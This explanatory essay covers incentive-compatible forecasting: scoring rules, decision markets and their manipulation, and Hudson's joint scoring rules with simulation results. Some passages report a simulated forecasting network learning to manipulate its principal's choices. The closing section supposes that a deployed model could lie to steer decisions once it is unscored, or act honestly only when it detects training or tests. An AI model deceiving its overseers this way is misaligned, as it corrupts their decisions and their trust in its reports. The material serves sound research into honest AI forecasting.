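Making the decision more random reduces the forecaster's gain from lying. If the company tested the favoured drug with probability only 0.6, lying would raise the eye drug's chance of being tested from 0.4 to 0.6, and the forecaster would benefit only if b exceeded about 0.156k. But even after honest reports, the company would test the worse drug 40% of the time.

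If the forecaster receives a fixed share s of the result and success is worth 1, honest advice is worth 0.5s to them, while steering the company to the eye drug is worth 0.25s + b. The forecaster therefore gains by lying when b exceeds 0.25s. Adding an accuracy bonus lowers this limit slightly, because the eye drug's result is easier to predict. With s = 1 and a bonus weight of 0.2, the limit falls from 0.25 to about 0.24.

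The two methods differ more when the drugs' chances are closer. If the chances differ by g, the lie costs the forecaster kg²/2 under inverse-probability scoring and sg under a share. As with the mayor's weather forecaster, neither method removes the incentive to lie about near-ties, but a share penalises small distortions much more heavily. The table shows how large k or s must be to deter the forecaster from lying about any pair of drugs whose chances differ by more than g. The average costs assume honest reports about the original two drugs and, for inverse-probability scoring, include a fee just large enough that an honest forecaster never expects a loss.

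| Difference g | k needed | Average cost | Share needed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25.6b | 1.6b | 4b | 2b |
| 0.10 | 160b | 10b | 10b | 5b |
| 0.01 | 16,000b | 1,000b | 100b | 50b |

But the forecaster's share can't exceed the whole result. If b is 0.02, or 2% of the value of a success, the company would need to give the forecaster twice the result to deter lies about differences of 0.01. Setting s = 1 amounts to McCarthy's proposal to sell the forecaster the business. The forecaster then lies only when it gains more from the worse drug than the project loses.

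The lies also differ in how easily the company can detect them. Under inverse-probability scoring, the forecaster overstates the eye drug's chance, and over many similar decisions the company could notice that drugs rated at 0.375 pass only a quarter of the time. A forecaster given a share of the result can report the eye drug's chance correctly and put the heart drug's just below it, so the only false forecast is for the drug that nobody tests.

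If the company knows b, it can apply Boutilier's remedy to either method by charging the forecaster b whenever it tests the eye drug. Boutilier's theorem doesn't cover drug trials, but dividing the score by the decision's probability makes the forecaster's expected score independent of the decision. The stake b is then the forecaster's only reason to care which drug the company tests, and the charge cancels it. The company must charge the full b, without dividing it by the probability of the test, because the forecaster's gain from the stock isn't divided by that probability either.

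## Decision markets

The drug company in the last two sections had a single forecaster. If twenty researchers each know something about the drugs, the company could pay each of them a quadratic score. But it would pay twenty times for whatever they all know and would still have to combine their reports. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule solves both problems. The forecasters take turns revising one shared forecast, and the company pays each of them only for how much they improve it.

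### Paying for improvements

The principal posts an opening forecast, and any trader may publicly replace the current forecast with a new one. A trader who changes it from r to r′ receives, once the outcome is known,

S(r′, y) − S(r, y).

*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes each trader as, in effect, paying the previous trader's score. The trader can't change that score, so paying it doesn't affect which report is best. In the table, Ann trades first and Ben second, under the quadratic score with k = 1.

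| Trader | Change in forecast | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| Ben | 0.7 to 0.6 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Both together | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.09 | −0.11 |

The principal pays only for the difference between the opening and final forecasts, however many people trade. If she opens at 0.5, she can lose at most 0.25 under this score, or about 0.69 under the logarithmic score.

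A trader who believes p and moves the forecast from r to p expects to gain (r − p)². The event's unpredictability does not affect this gain because it lowers the expected scores of r and p equally. Traders therefore earn only by correcting a wrong forecast, even when the event is easy to predict.

The principal can also run the market by selling shares that pay 1 if the event happens, at a price that rises as people buy. Under the logarithmic score, a trader who wants to raise the price from 0.5 to 0.88 buys two shares for 1.43 in total. The trader gains 0.57 if the event happens and loses 1.43 if it doesn't. These amounts equal the change in the logarithmic score when the forecast moves from 0.5 to 0.88.

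The guarantee of honesty covers one trade at a time. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, gives an example in which an expert receives clues about a quantity on Sunday and Tuesday, and the public receives one on Monday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so anyone who sees a high clue and a low one can average them to get the exact answer. If the expert reveals her first clue, there is a 50% chance that the public will know the answer on Monday and leave her nothing to add. If she stays silent, there is a 75% chance that she can announce the answer herself on Tuesday. Ban proposes discounting each prediction's score according to when the trader makes it, steeply enough that traders don't gain by waiting. Under mild conditions, this works unless the traders' information is perfectly correlated.

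### One market for each option

In 1999 Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions. The principal opens a market for each option, compares the final prices and picks one. She then pays the traders in that option's market according to the result and cancels all trades in the others. In 2000 Hanson extended the idea to a form of government he called "futarchy". Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. A proposal would become law if the market prices implied that it would raise the measure.

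Hanson's first proposal did not analyse the traders' incentives. Chen and colleagues show what can go wrong when a company uses decision markets to choose between investing in solar and wind energy. The current prices give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is 1/3. If she corrects the solar price, the company chooses wind and cancels her trade, so she earns nothing. If she also moves the wind price to 0, the company chooses solar, and under the quadratic score with k = 1 she expects to earn (2/3 − 1/3)² ≈ 0.11. By her estimates, this lowers the company's chance of a profit from 2/5 with wind to 1/3 with solar.

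A trader wants the company to choose the option whose price she can correct the most, whereas the single drug forecaster wanted it to choose the option easiest to predict.

Lowering wind's price is risky if other people can still trade. Someone who knows that wind's chance is 0.4 can raise its price from 0 to 0.4, which leads the company to choose wind. That trader expects to earn 0.16, and the trader who lowered the price expects to lose the same amount.

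In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated such markets with simple learning programs as traders. The principal wanted to pick an urn in which two thirds of the balls were red rather than one in which a third were. Each program drew a ball from one of two urns and then revised the forecasts for both.

When the principal always picked the urn with the higher forecast, a program trading alone usually learned to report accurately, even though lying would have earned it more. In some runs it learned to understate the chances of the other urn after drawing a red ball. When three programs traded in turn, the first learned to overstate both urns' chances and the others corrected the overstatement. The final forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but the first program earned far more than the other two. These programs learned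 by small adjustments, which makes it hard to discover a lie that increases earnings only when it is large, so the result is weak evidence about more capable traders.

### Who needs to know the probabilities

The company can get honest forecasts again by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the payments by that chance, as it did with a single forecaster. But with many traders, the chances depend on the final prices, which nobody knows until trading ends.

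Like the single forecaster, traders don't need to know the probability that each option will be chosen. Dividing a trade's payment by the probability of the chosen option keeps the expected payment the same however later traders affect the decision, so traders only have to trust that every option has some chance. A single forecaster's principal can rule out an option in rare cases, but Chen and colleagues prove that in a market every option must always have some chance.

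Under this method, traders may owe the company large sums. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, avoid this by having traders pay for shares in advance. A share in the eye drug, which the company will test with probability 0.1, pays 10 if the company tests the drug and it passes, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the drug has a 0.25 chance of passing values the share at 0.1 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.25, the same as in an ordinary prediction market. The company keeps the money traders paid for shares in the drug it doesn't test.

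Their design gives traders the same expected profit as adjusted scores but moves risk from the traders to the company. In their numerical example, which uses the logarithmic score, the price of success starts at 0.5 for both options. One trader buys two shares in the success of the first option and one share in the failure of the second, which raises the price of success to 0.88 for the first and lowers it to 0.27 for the second. The table gives the worst losses for two probabilities of choosing the second option.

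| Chance of the second option | Trader's worst loss, adjusted scores | Trader's worst loss, shares | Company's worst loss, adjusted scores | Company's worst loss, shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 62 | 2.1 | 38 | 98 |

With shares, the company also can't know its worst loss in advance, because traders may buy any number of them. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk. An insurer would receive a premium for each option and pay out a larger sum if the company chose that option. The company could then choose the worse option very rarely without risking ruin, provided the insurer could pay.

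### Scoring against a stand-in

A company that is never willing to run a trial of the worse drug can score the forecasts against something other than the trial. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suppose that the principal has private evidence. The drug company, for example, might have run a small laboratory test on one of the drugs and kept the result secret. Traders forecast, for each drug, the chance that such a test would be favourable. After trading ends, the company scores the forecasts for the drug it tested against that result and chooses whichever drug now looks better.

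In their simulations, the evidence is favourable with probability 2/3 if the option will succeed and 1/3 if it will fail. An option with a success chance of p therefore has a (1 + p)/3 chance of favourable evidence. Traders who give the heart drug a 0.5 chance of success forecast a 0.5 chance of a favourable test, and traders who give the eye drug a 0.25 chance of success forecast about 0.42. The company can calculate each drug's chance of success from these forecasts. Its choice of drug doesn't affect the payments, so traders have no reason to steer it towards a drug whose price they can correct.

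The forecasts depend only weakly on the drug's chance of success, which is what the company wants to know. A trader who overstates that chance by 0.3 changes the forecast of the test by only 0.1, so the quadratic penalty is a ninth as large as it would be for forecasts of the trial itself. The company also has to report its evidence honestly and know how closely that evidence is related to success.

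If the company has no evidence, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest paying one adviser a share of the project's result for her private information, then asking the other traders to forecast what she reported. Alternatively, the company can ask two people for their information, reward them for agreeing, and penalize them for agreeing blindly, with the penalty based on earlier tasks. Neither method works if the people who supply the evidence collude with the traders.

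### Traders who want a particular decision

Under all of these designs, a trader who owns stock in the eye drug's manufacturer still has an incentive to lie. The company could charge a known stakeholder for the value of the decision, but in an anonymous market it doesn't know who has a stake, so it has to rely on other traders to undo the manipulation.

If the company always tests the drug with the higher price and cancels trades on the other, traders may have no reason to correct a manipulated price. Suppose the heart and eye drugs are correctly priced at 0.5 and 0.25, and the stockholder raises the eye drug's price to 0.55. If a trader moves it back to 0.25, the company tests the heart drug and cancels the correction, so the trader earns nothing. To earn the 0.09 that the correction is worth, the trader would also have to push the heart drug's price below 0.25, so that the company still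 tested the eye drug. Dividing each payment by the probability that the company would test that drug solves this problem, because the correction is then worth 0.09 on average whichever drug the company favours.

Other traders also have to recognise that the price is wrong, which is hard if the manipulator knows something they don't. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues study a health agency that orders flu vaccines according to a market's forecast. A vaccine manufacturer trades first, and everyone knows that it wants a high forecast.

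Suppose the manufacturer's private data imply that the chance of a widespread outbreak is either 0.6 or 0.4, and that convincing the market of the higher figure is worth 0.08 in extra sales. Under the quadratic score with k = 1, a manufacturer that believes 0.4 loses only 0.04 by reporting 0.6, so it would lie, and the other traders can't trust a report of 0.6. But the same manufacturer would lose 0.09 by reporting 0.7, which is more than the extra sales are worth. A manufacturer that believes 0.6 loses only 0.01 by reporting 0.7, so it can exaggerate to show that it doesn't believe 0.4. The next trader infers that the true figure is 0.6, moves the price there and collects the 0.01.

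Chen, Gao and colleagues compare this to the economist Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers earn costly degrees that less able workers would not find worthwhile. They prove that under the logarithmic score such an outcome is always possible if the traders' private signals are independent. Under the quadratic score, it is impossible if the stake is too large. In the example, a manufacturer that believes 0.4 can lose at most 0.36, by reporting 1. If the lie is worth more than that, the manufacturer cannot prove its honesty with any report.

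Even when one equilibrium has full disclosure, there may be others in which the manufacturer makes the same report whatever it knows. If the other traders aren't sure whether the manufacturer has a stake, and the stake would be large, no equilibrium reveals all its information. In an earlier model by Dimitrov and Sami, which the paper describes, a stake can also come from another market. A trader may accept a loss in one market to mislead someone who will trade in a related one, then profit by correcting that person's mistake.

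Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, reach a more favourable conclusion. In their model, the other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants, but they allow for the price that manipulators aim for on average, so that average has no effect on the market price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate, because it makes informed trading more profitable, which gives traders more reason to become informed. This assumes that other traders can acquire the relevant information, whereas in the flu example only the manufacturer has it.

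### Manipulation in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested manipulation experimentally in 2006. Participants with different information about an asset's value traded it, and in some sessions half of them received a bonus that rose with the median trading price. Those with the bonus tried to push prices up, but prices stayed as accurate as in sessions without it because the other participants, who knew some traders had the bonus, counteracted them by accepting trades at lower prices.

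In a 2007 experiment by Oprea and colleagues, traders exchanged an asset worth either 0 or 100, and each had a clue to its value that was right two times out of three. Observers who saw only the market guessed the value. Some of the traders were manipulators, who shared a target value unrelated to the true one and received a bonus that depended on the percentage of observers who guessed the target. The manipulators had no effect on the accuracy of the guesses.

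In both experiments, manipulators lost their own money when they traded at bad prices. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed this restraint. Eight traders received clues of the same kind over 20 periods, and in one session a manipulator joined them for 16 of the periods. The manipulator had ample funds, knew the asset's true value and was paid only according to how much money observers bet on the wrong outcome. These manipulators did mislead the observers and destroy the market's ability to combine the traders' information. However, they mainly affected the prices of completed trades, and the outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative.

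Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulators and ran only one session of each type, so their result shows that manipulation can succeed but not how often it would. The three experiments suggest that other traders undo manipulation when they know its direction and the manipulator bears the losses, but may fail to do so when a manipulator has enough money and cares only about the decision. All three used markets for a single asset, where a correct trade always pays, and none tested markets that cancel trades on the rejected option.

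The principal can also lose by being too suspicious. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, 2021), managers made too little use of market prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies when there was no manipulation.

### What a conditional price measures

A decision market can mislead the principal even if every trader is honest and has no stake in the decision. Suppose a company's project has a 0.8 chance of success in good conditions and a 0.3 chance in bad ones, whoever manages it. The board can see the conditions but the traders can't, and it replaces the manager only when conditions are bad. Traders will then price success at 0.8 conditional on the board keeping the manager and at 0.3 conditional on the board replacing him. Someone who read the gap as the effect of replacement would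 conclude that replacing the manager lowers the chance of success by 0.5, when it has no effect.

The price could also be higher for the worse choice. In the table, good and bad conditions are equally likely, and each price is compared with the chance of success if the board made that choice whatever the conditions.

| Effect of replacing the manager | Price if kept | Price if replaced | Chance if always kept | Chance if always replaced |
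|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Raises the chance by 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

A better scoring rule would not help, because 0.3 is the correct forecast for the cases in which the board replaces the manager. The prices reflect the board's reasons for replacing the manager as well as the effect of doing so.

Letting prices make the decision, as in futarchy, prevents the board's private information from affecting it. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that this isn't enough, because traders still value a bet only in the cases where it won't be cancelled. Whether a bet is cancelled can depend on information that reaches the market later.

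For example, suppose the current manager has a known 0.5 chance of success. A candidate's chance is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.2, which averages 0.45. The company will hire the candidate if her price is above 0.5 when trading ends, and there is a 50% chance that someone will discover her true ability before then and trade on it. If the news is bad, her price collapses and the company cancels all bets on her, so early traders can ignore that case. Of the remaining cases, a third bring good news and two thirds bring none. Her average chance of success in these cases is

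(0.7 + 2 × 0.45)/3 ≈ 0.53.

Traders will therefore pay more than 0.5. If no news arrives, the company hires her, although the current manager would have been the better choice. Traders who sell at the last minute won't prevent this, because the company cancels their trades if the price falls below 0.5, leaving them no profit.

Hanson replied that the flaw is minor and can be managed. He suggested, among other things, letting decision makers and their advisors trade, announcing the time of the decision in advance, and randomly rejecting a small share of proposals that would otherwise pass. In the hiring example, the first suggestion works if someone who knows the candidate's ability always trades, because her price then falls to 0.2 whenever she is the weaker choice. Announcing the time doesn't help, for the reason just given. Random rejection doesn't help either, because bets on the candidate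 would still count only when the company hired her.

Choosing at random between the options removes the fault if the company pays the traders correctly. Suppose replacement has no effect, and the board tosses a coin to decide in 10% of cases and otherwise follows its usual policy. If all bets on the chosen option count equally, the prices still differ, at 0.775 and 0.325. If only the bets in the coin-toss cases count, both prices are 0.55. Dividing each payment by the probability of the decision also gives 0.55, provided the board uses the probability it actually gave that decision under the conditions it saw. Both methods require the board to make what it considers the wrong choice in 5% of cases.

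Proxy forecasting avoids the fault without random decisions, because the payments don't depend on what the board does. The board could also publish what it knows before trading ends, so that traders know the conditions and the price for the chosen option is right for them. But if the board never keeps a manager in bad conditions, nobody can check the price for keeping one against a result.

### Decision markets in use

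Organisations have used markets to choose between options, though without the safeguards described here. In 2005 and 2006, GE Energy ran "Imagination Markets", in which employees traded securities on ideas for new technology. Chen, Gao and colleagues report that the ideas with the highest average prices over the last five days of trading won research funding. An employee who wanted funding for an idea therefore had a reason to buy its security.

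The cryptocurrency organisation MetaDAO has governed itself by a form of futarchy since 2023. For each proposal, people trade MetaDAO's token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market. The proposal passes if the average price in the "pass" market is high enough relative to the price in the "fail" market. MetaDAO then reverses the trades in the market for the outcome that didn't happen. Traders who want a proposal to pass can try to raise the price in the "pass" market, and anyone who trades against them to correct the price may have their trades reversed, as in the example of the eye drug.

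## Scoring forecasters against each other

In a decision market, a trader earns most if the company chooses the option whose price is most wrong. If two forecasters know the same things, neither can exploit the other's mistakes, so scoring them against each other gives them no reason to care which option the company chooses. The economist Rubi Hudson developed this idea in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Scoring forecasters this way lets the company choose the best option every time, without randomising or putting a value on success.

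### How the scores cancel

In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) had already proposed paying each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. These payments add up to zero, so the forecasters in effect pay each other. As in a market scoring rule, subtracting the others' scores doesn't change which report is best.

Hudson applies this payment to conditional forecasts, scoring only those for the option the principal takes. Suppose the company asks two forecasters, Ann and Ben, about a drug with a chance p of passing its trial, and then tests it. Under the quadratic score, Ann expects −k[(r₁ − p)² + p(1 − p)] for her report r₁, and Ben's expected score has the same form. Subtracting his from hers gives her expected payment:

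k[(r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)²].

The unpredictability term p(1 − p) cancels. A more predictable drug would raise both scores equally, so neither forecaster would gain from it. Pooling the outcomes of several trials also removes this term, but subtracting a rival's score requires only one trial.

### The optimistic rule

When Ann and Ben disagree, the company needs a way to combine their forecasts. Under Hudson's optimistic rule, it judges each drug only by its most favourable forecast and tests the drug that ranks highest. The table shows what happens when the heart drug has a 0.5 chance, the eye drug has a 0.25 chance and k = 1.

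| Ann's reports (heart, eye) | Ben's reports (heart, eye) | Drug tested | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | Heart | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | Heart | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.25 | Eye | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | Eye | 0 | 0 |

Understating the heart drug's figure, which benefited a single forecaster, now lowers Ann's score by 0.09 and doesn't change the decision. If both forecasters understate it, the company tests the eye drug, but either forecaster could then gain 0.09 by correcting the figure.

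Hudson's main theorem covers two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can raise its expected payment by changing only its own reports. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the best option and every forecast for that option is accurate. Suppose there are several drugs and the heart drug, with its 0.5 chance, is the best. The proof, ignoring ties, is as follows.

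1. In equilibrium, every forecaster expects exactly zero. A forecaster who is honest about every drug makes no error on the one the company tests, so it expects at least zero. The payments add up to zero, so if nobody expects less than zero, nobody expects more.
2. Nobody reports more than 0.5 for any drug. Otherwise the company would test a drug with an inflated figure. A forecaster other than the one who gave the highest figure could report that drug's true chance without changing the decision, and would then expect more than zero. That contradicts the first step.
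3. Nobody reports less than 0.5 for the heart drug. Otherwise another forecaster could report exactly 0.5 for it. No drug has a higher figure, so the company would test the heart drug, and the honest forecaster would again expect more than zero.
4. Every forecaster therefore reports 0.5 for the heart drug, and the company tests it.

The same argument works when a trial has many possible results. The principal has to say which of two forecasts she prefers, but she never has to assign a numerical value to any result.

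A principal may be unwilling to ignore the lower of two conflicting forecasts. Hudson proves that, with two forecasters, the principal can average their reports and keep the guarantee if her preferences meet a mild consistency condition, which anyone who maximises an average value satisfies. With more forecasters, averaging can fail. Suppose six forecasters all report 0 for the heart drug and 0.25 for the eye drug. One of them acting alone can raise the heart drug's average to at most 0.17 and lower the eye drug's to at most 0.21, so the company still tests the eye drug and no forecaster gains by being the only one to tell the truth. Two of them together could get the heart drug tested and gain from the others' errors. The principal can restore the guarantee for any number of forecasters by picking one at random and following its reports.

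### Only this kind of score works

Hudson also proves that a symmetric score can guarantee this for any principal's preferences only if it equals the forecaster's own score minus the average of the others' scores, apart from a fee that the forecaster's own reports can't affect.

Subtracting only part of the rival's score is not enough. Suppose the heart drug's chance is 0.3, the eye drug's is 0.25, and the company subtracts half of the rival's score. If both forecasters report 0.2 for the heart drug, the company tests the eye drug and each forecaster expects a score of −0.094. A forecaster who corrected the heart drug's figure to 0.3 would get that drug tested and expect −0.100, so neither corrects it. If the company subtracted the rival's full score, a forecaster would expect 0.01 from correcting the figure and zero from leaving it.

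Hudson concludes that AI developers are unlikely to create incentives for honest conditional forecasts by accident. But the theorem covers only symmetric scores. A principal who can put a value on the result can use two forecasters more simply, by paying one a share of the result for recommending a drug and then paying the other an ordinary score for forecasting how the recommended drug will do. This works even if the two forecasters know different things.

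### Forecasts for the options not taken

The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for the drugs that the company leaves untested, but large errors can be risky. If Ann's figure for the eye drug is far enough off, Ben can exaggerate that drug's chances until the company tests it and still be closer to the truth than she is. How far off she has to be depends on the score. Ben has to report slightly more than 0.5 to get the eye drug tested. Under the quadratic score, that is as far from the truth as a report of 0, so Ann can safely report 0. Under the logarithmic score, Ben profits if Ann reports less than about 0.08.

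A stricter rule makes honesty about every drug the only equilibrium. The company tests a drug on which the forecasters disagree, and chooses the best drug only when they agree on every drug. If only one forecaster lied, the company would test a drug that forecaster had lied about. If both told the same lie, either could score better by telling the truth. But even a tiny error in a report would count as disagreement, so the company could end up testing a terrible drug.

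Limited randomisation is more practical. A company with a single forecaster has to give every drug some chance of being tested, even one that might kill patients. With competing forecasters, it can randomise only among the drugs it would be willing to test. For example, it might test the drug with the highest figure 98% of the time, and otherwise choose at random among drugs with a figure of at least 0.2. Hudson proves that under rules of this kind, every drug with some chance of being tested gets an accurate forecast, and the company gives each drug the same chance as it would if it knew the true probabilities. The company doesn't have to divide the payments by those chances, so the payments don't become extreme when a chance is small.

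The conditions on the randomisation are mild:

- improving the forecast for one option must not reduce that option's chance to zero;
- worsening the forecast for one option must not reduce another option's chance to zero;
- changing the forecast for an option that has no chance before or after the change must not affect the others.

Hudson's intended use is training an AI system on the predicted results of actions nobody carries out. Forecasts biased towards predictable options would teach it to propose actions that are easy to predict rather than good ones.

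### Searching many options

Conditional forecasts remove the forecaster's influence only if the options are specific. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks a forecaster how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. The forecasts could still affect which dish the diner chooses. Treating every dish as a separate option solves this but multiplies the number of options.

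Instead of asking for a forecast for every dish, the diner can divide the dishes into two halves, ask what would happen if they chose from each half, keep the better half and repeat. With 1,000 dishes this takes ten rounds. The forecasters know that in the last round the diner will choose the better of two dishes, so by working backwards they can treat each half as equivalent to its best dish. Hudson shows that this process preserves the incentives for honesty. A capable forecaster could shorten it further by predicting which dish the diner will end up choosing. The diner then compares that dish with all the others as a group, and if the prediction was right, one comparison is enough.

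### Experiments with small networks

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. The principal had randomly generated preferences and chose by the softmax rule, which made its choices partly random. A second network learned to forecast the outcomes. Its training took into account how changing a forecast would change the principal's choice, so it learned to exploit its influence on that choice.

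Hudson compared three ways of training the forecaster:

- on its own score, with no rival;
- against an exact copy of itself, whose score the training treated as fixed;
- against a second forecast from the same network, made with different random parts of the network switched off, a technique called dropout.

The network trained without a rival became the most accurate about the actions the principal chose, because its forecasts led her to choose predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off early. With either kind of rival, both measures of accuracy kept improving and the principal's utility ended higher. The differences from training without a rival were statistically significant.

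The problem reinforced itself in the network without a rival. The worse its forecast for an action was, the more it gained by steering the principal away from that action and the less it gained by correcting the forecast.

In a second experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to manipulate the principal and trained them against each kind of rival, or with a stop gradient that made training ignore the forecast's effect on her choice. The dropout pair stopped manipulating her fastest and most completely, though its advantage was statistically significant only over the stop gradient, not over the exact copy. The preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* suggested that the principal tried a wider range of actions with the dropout pair. The published version suggests instead that small differences between the two forecasts gave the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get its action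 chosen.

The exact copy performed almost identically to the stop gradient, as the algebra implies. Two identical forecasts always earn the same score, so changing the principal's choice can't change the difference between them. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that competition with a copy adds anything beyond ignoring the forecast's influence during training. It also doesn't show what a more capable system would do if it deliberately searched for the report with the highest score.

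The results held when the principal averaged the forecasts, when she considered only the better half of the actions, when Hudson used the quadratic score instead of the logarithmic one, and when more than two forecasters competed. But all the tests used the same kind of artificial environment. Hudson has since founded a nonprofit, Principled Agents, with a £132,000 grant from the UK's AI Security Institute. By late 2026 its agenda had broadened to training goals based on informed, unmanipulated human approval. Johannes Treutlein, a former co-author who supports the work, advised Hudson to test ideas early on frontier models and realistic tasks.

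### Forecasters who know different things

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose Ann knows them, but Ben mistakenly believes that the heart drug's chance is 0.4 and the eye drug's is 0.45. If Ann is honest, the company tests the heart drug, and she expects to earn 0.1² = 0.01 from Ben's error. If she lowers her forecast for the heart drug to 0.4, the company tests the eye drug, and she expects to earn 0.2² = 0.04. She therefore has the same incentive as a trader in a decision market.

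If Ben has private information, Ann does best to report the eye drug's chance of success given that the company tests it, as with the job candidate in the decision market. This may differ from her own estimate, because the company is more likely to test the drug if Ben has seen good news.

In an account of the project, Hudson wrote that he had worked extensively on the problem of private information and concluded that it probably has no solution without unrealistic assumptions. He considered it less urgent when both forecasts come from the same network, since they then draw on the same information. Differences in information also did not affect the simulation's results.

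### Forecasters who cooperate

Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, show that forecasters who disagree with each other can profit by cooperating against the rest. Suppose Ann gives an event a 0.2 chance, Ben gives it 0.8, and both compete with a third forecaster. If Ann and Ben agree to report 0.5, their combined quadratic score rises by 0.18 whether or not the event happens. Their combined payment rises by 0.09, at the third forecaster's expense, and they can share the profit. The principal no longer learns what either believes.

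Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, proposed scoring forecasters in random pairs and argued that no group could then expect to gain by colluding. But the proof covers changes to one forecaster's report with the partner's held fixed, and colluders can change both. Suppose Ann and Ben are paired and report their beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8. Each expects to earn 0.36 from what they see as the other's error. If they agree to report 0 and 1 instead, each expects to earn 0.60. The agreement amounts to a larger bet between them, and both expect to gain from it because they disagree.

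If the forecasters share the same beliefs, as Hudson's theorem assumes, they can't raise their expected payments by colluding. Telling the same lie wouldn't lower those payments either, but Edwards points out that each forecaster would gain by breaking the agreement and telling the truth.

That temptation may not work on two copies of the same AI model, although using copies is the easiest way to ensure shared knowledge. A copy has a reason to be honest if it treats the other copy's report as fixed. But if it expects the other copy to reason exactly as it does, it may conclude that their reports will always match, in which case its payment would be zero whatever it said and it would have no reason to prefer the truth.

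### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

Joint scoring removes the stake in the decision that the score creates, but not a stake that comes from something else. Suppose Ann and Ben each gain b if the company tests the eye drug. *Joint Scoring Rules* does not analyse this case, so the calculations that follow are not from that paper.

Under the optimistic rule, Ann can't get the eye drug tested by understating the heart drug, because Ben's figure of 0.5 still counts. She has to report slightly more than 0.5 for the eye drug, which costs her

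k(0.5 − 0.25)² = 0.0625k.

If b is more than about 0.0625k, honesty is no longer an equilibrium, because either forecaster would gain by exaggerating. Ben has no reason to stop Ann from exaggerating, since he gains b from the decision and 0.0625k from her error.

With a smaller stake, honesty remains an equilibrium, but a joint lie can be one too. Suppose both report 0.375 for the heart drug and Ann reports slightly more for the eye drug. She loses 0.0156k by lying and forgoes another 0.0156k by not correcting the heart drug's figure. She therefore prefers to keep lying if b exceeds about 0.031k, and so does Ben.

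Averaging the reports would make lying even easier. Ann could report 0 for the heart drug and slightly more than 0.25 for the eye drug. If Ben were honest, the eye drug would have the higher average. Ann's figure for it would be nearly right, so she would lose almost nothing by lying, and any stake at all would tempt her to do it.

Giving the forecasters opposed stakes only partly helps. If Ben instead gains b when the company tests the heart drug, he won't join Ann in understating its chances, so the joint lie disappears. But under the optimistic rule, the company ignores his honest figure for the eye drug, so Ann still gains by exaggerating once b exceeds 0.0625k. Ben can respond by exaggerating the heart drug's chances. With b = 0.1k, there is an equilibrium in which the highest figure for each drug is about 0.56. The company learns neither drug's true chance and can't tell which is better.

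Raising k deters these lies, and it is cheaper here than it was for the mayor and her weather forecaster. If Ann and Ben make identical reports, their scores cancel whatever happens, so no money changes hands however large k is. But honest forecasters rarely agree exactly. To rule out both kinds of lie about drugs whose chances differ by 0.01, k has to be about 20,000b. With k that large, Ben would expect to pay Ann 200b if his honest estimate were wrong by 0.1.

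If the company knows the stakes, it can again cancel them by charging each forecaster b whenever it tests the eye drug, but the forecasters may then refuse to take part. Boutilier found a related problem in markets where each expert pays for the previous one's forecast. A payment that keeps experts honest may not make up for what they lose by taking part, so such a market may work only if the principal can force them to participate.

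## Training AI systems to forecast honestly

Unlike a human forecaster, who can refuse to take part if the payments don't suit her, a language model has no choice about being trained. Its developer scores its answers and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely. This works whether or not the model wants a high score. A proper scoring rule used in training therefore selects among possible models. Developers usually stop scoring a model once they release it.

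Which earlier results apply depends on the kind of model that training produces. Training might produce a model that picks whichever report it expects to score best. All the results about forecasters who care only about their score apply to this model. It would exaggerate the risk of a petrol shortage if doing so made shortages more predictable, and a developer could change its behaviour by changing the score.

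Training could instead produce a model that prefers some events or decisions to others, like the weather forecaster who wanted the mayor to rent the hall. During training, each lie lowers the model's expected score, so the adjustments tend to weaken whatever caused the lie. After release, nobody scores the model's forecasts, so k is effectively zero and even a tiny stake could make lying worthwhile. The developer can't deduct the stake because she doesn't know its size and has no payment to deduct it from. A model that could tell training from use might also be honest only in training. Bengio and colleagues cite recent experiments in which models recognised tests and changed their behaviour.

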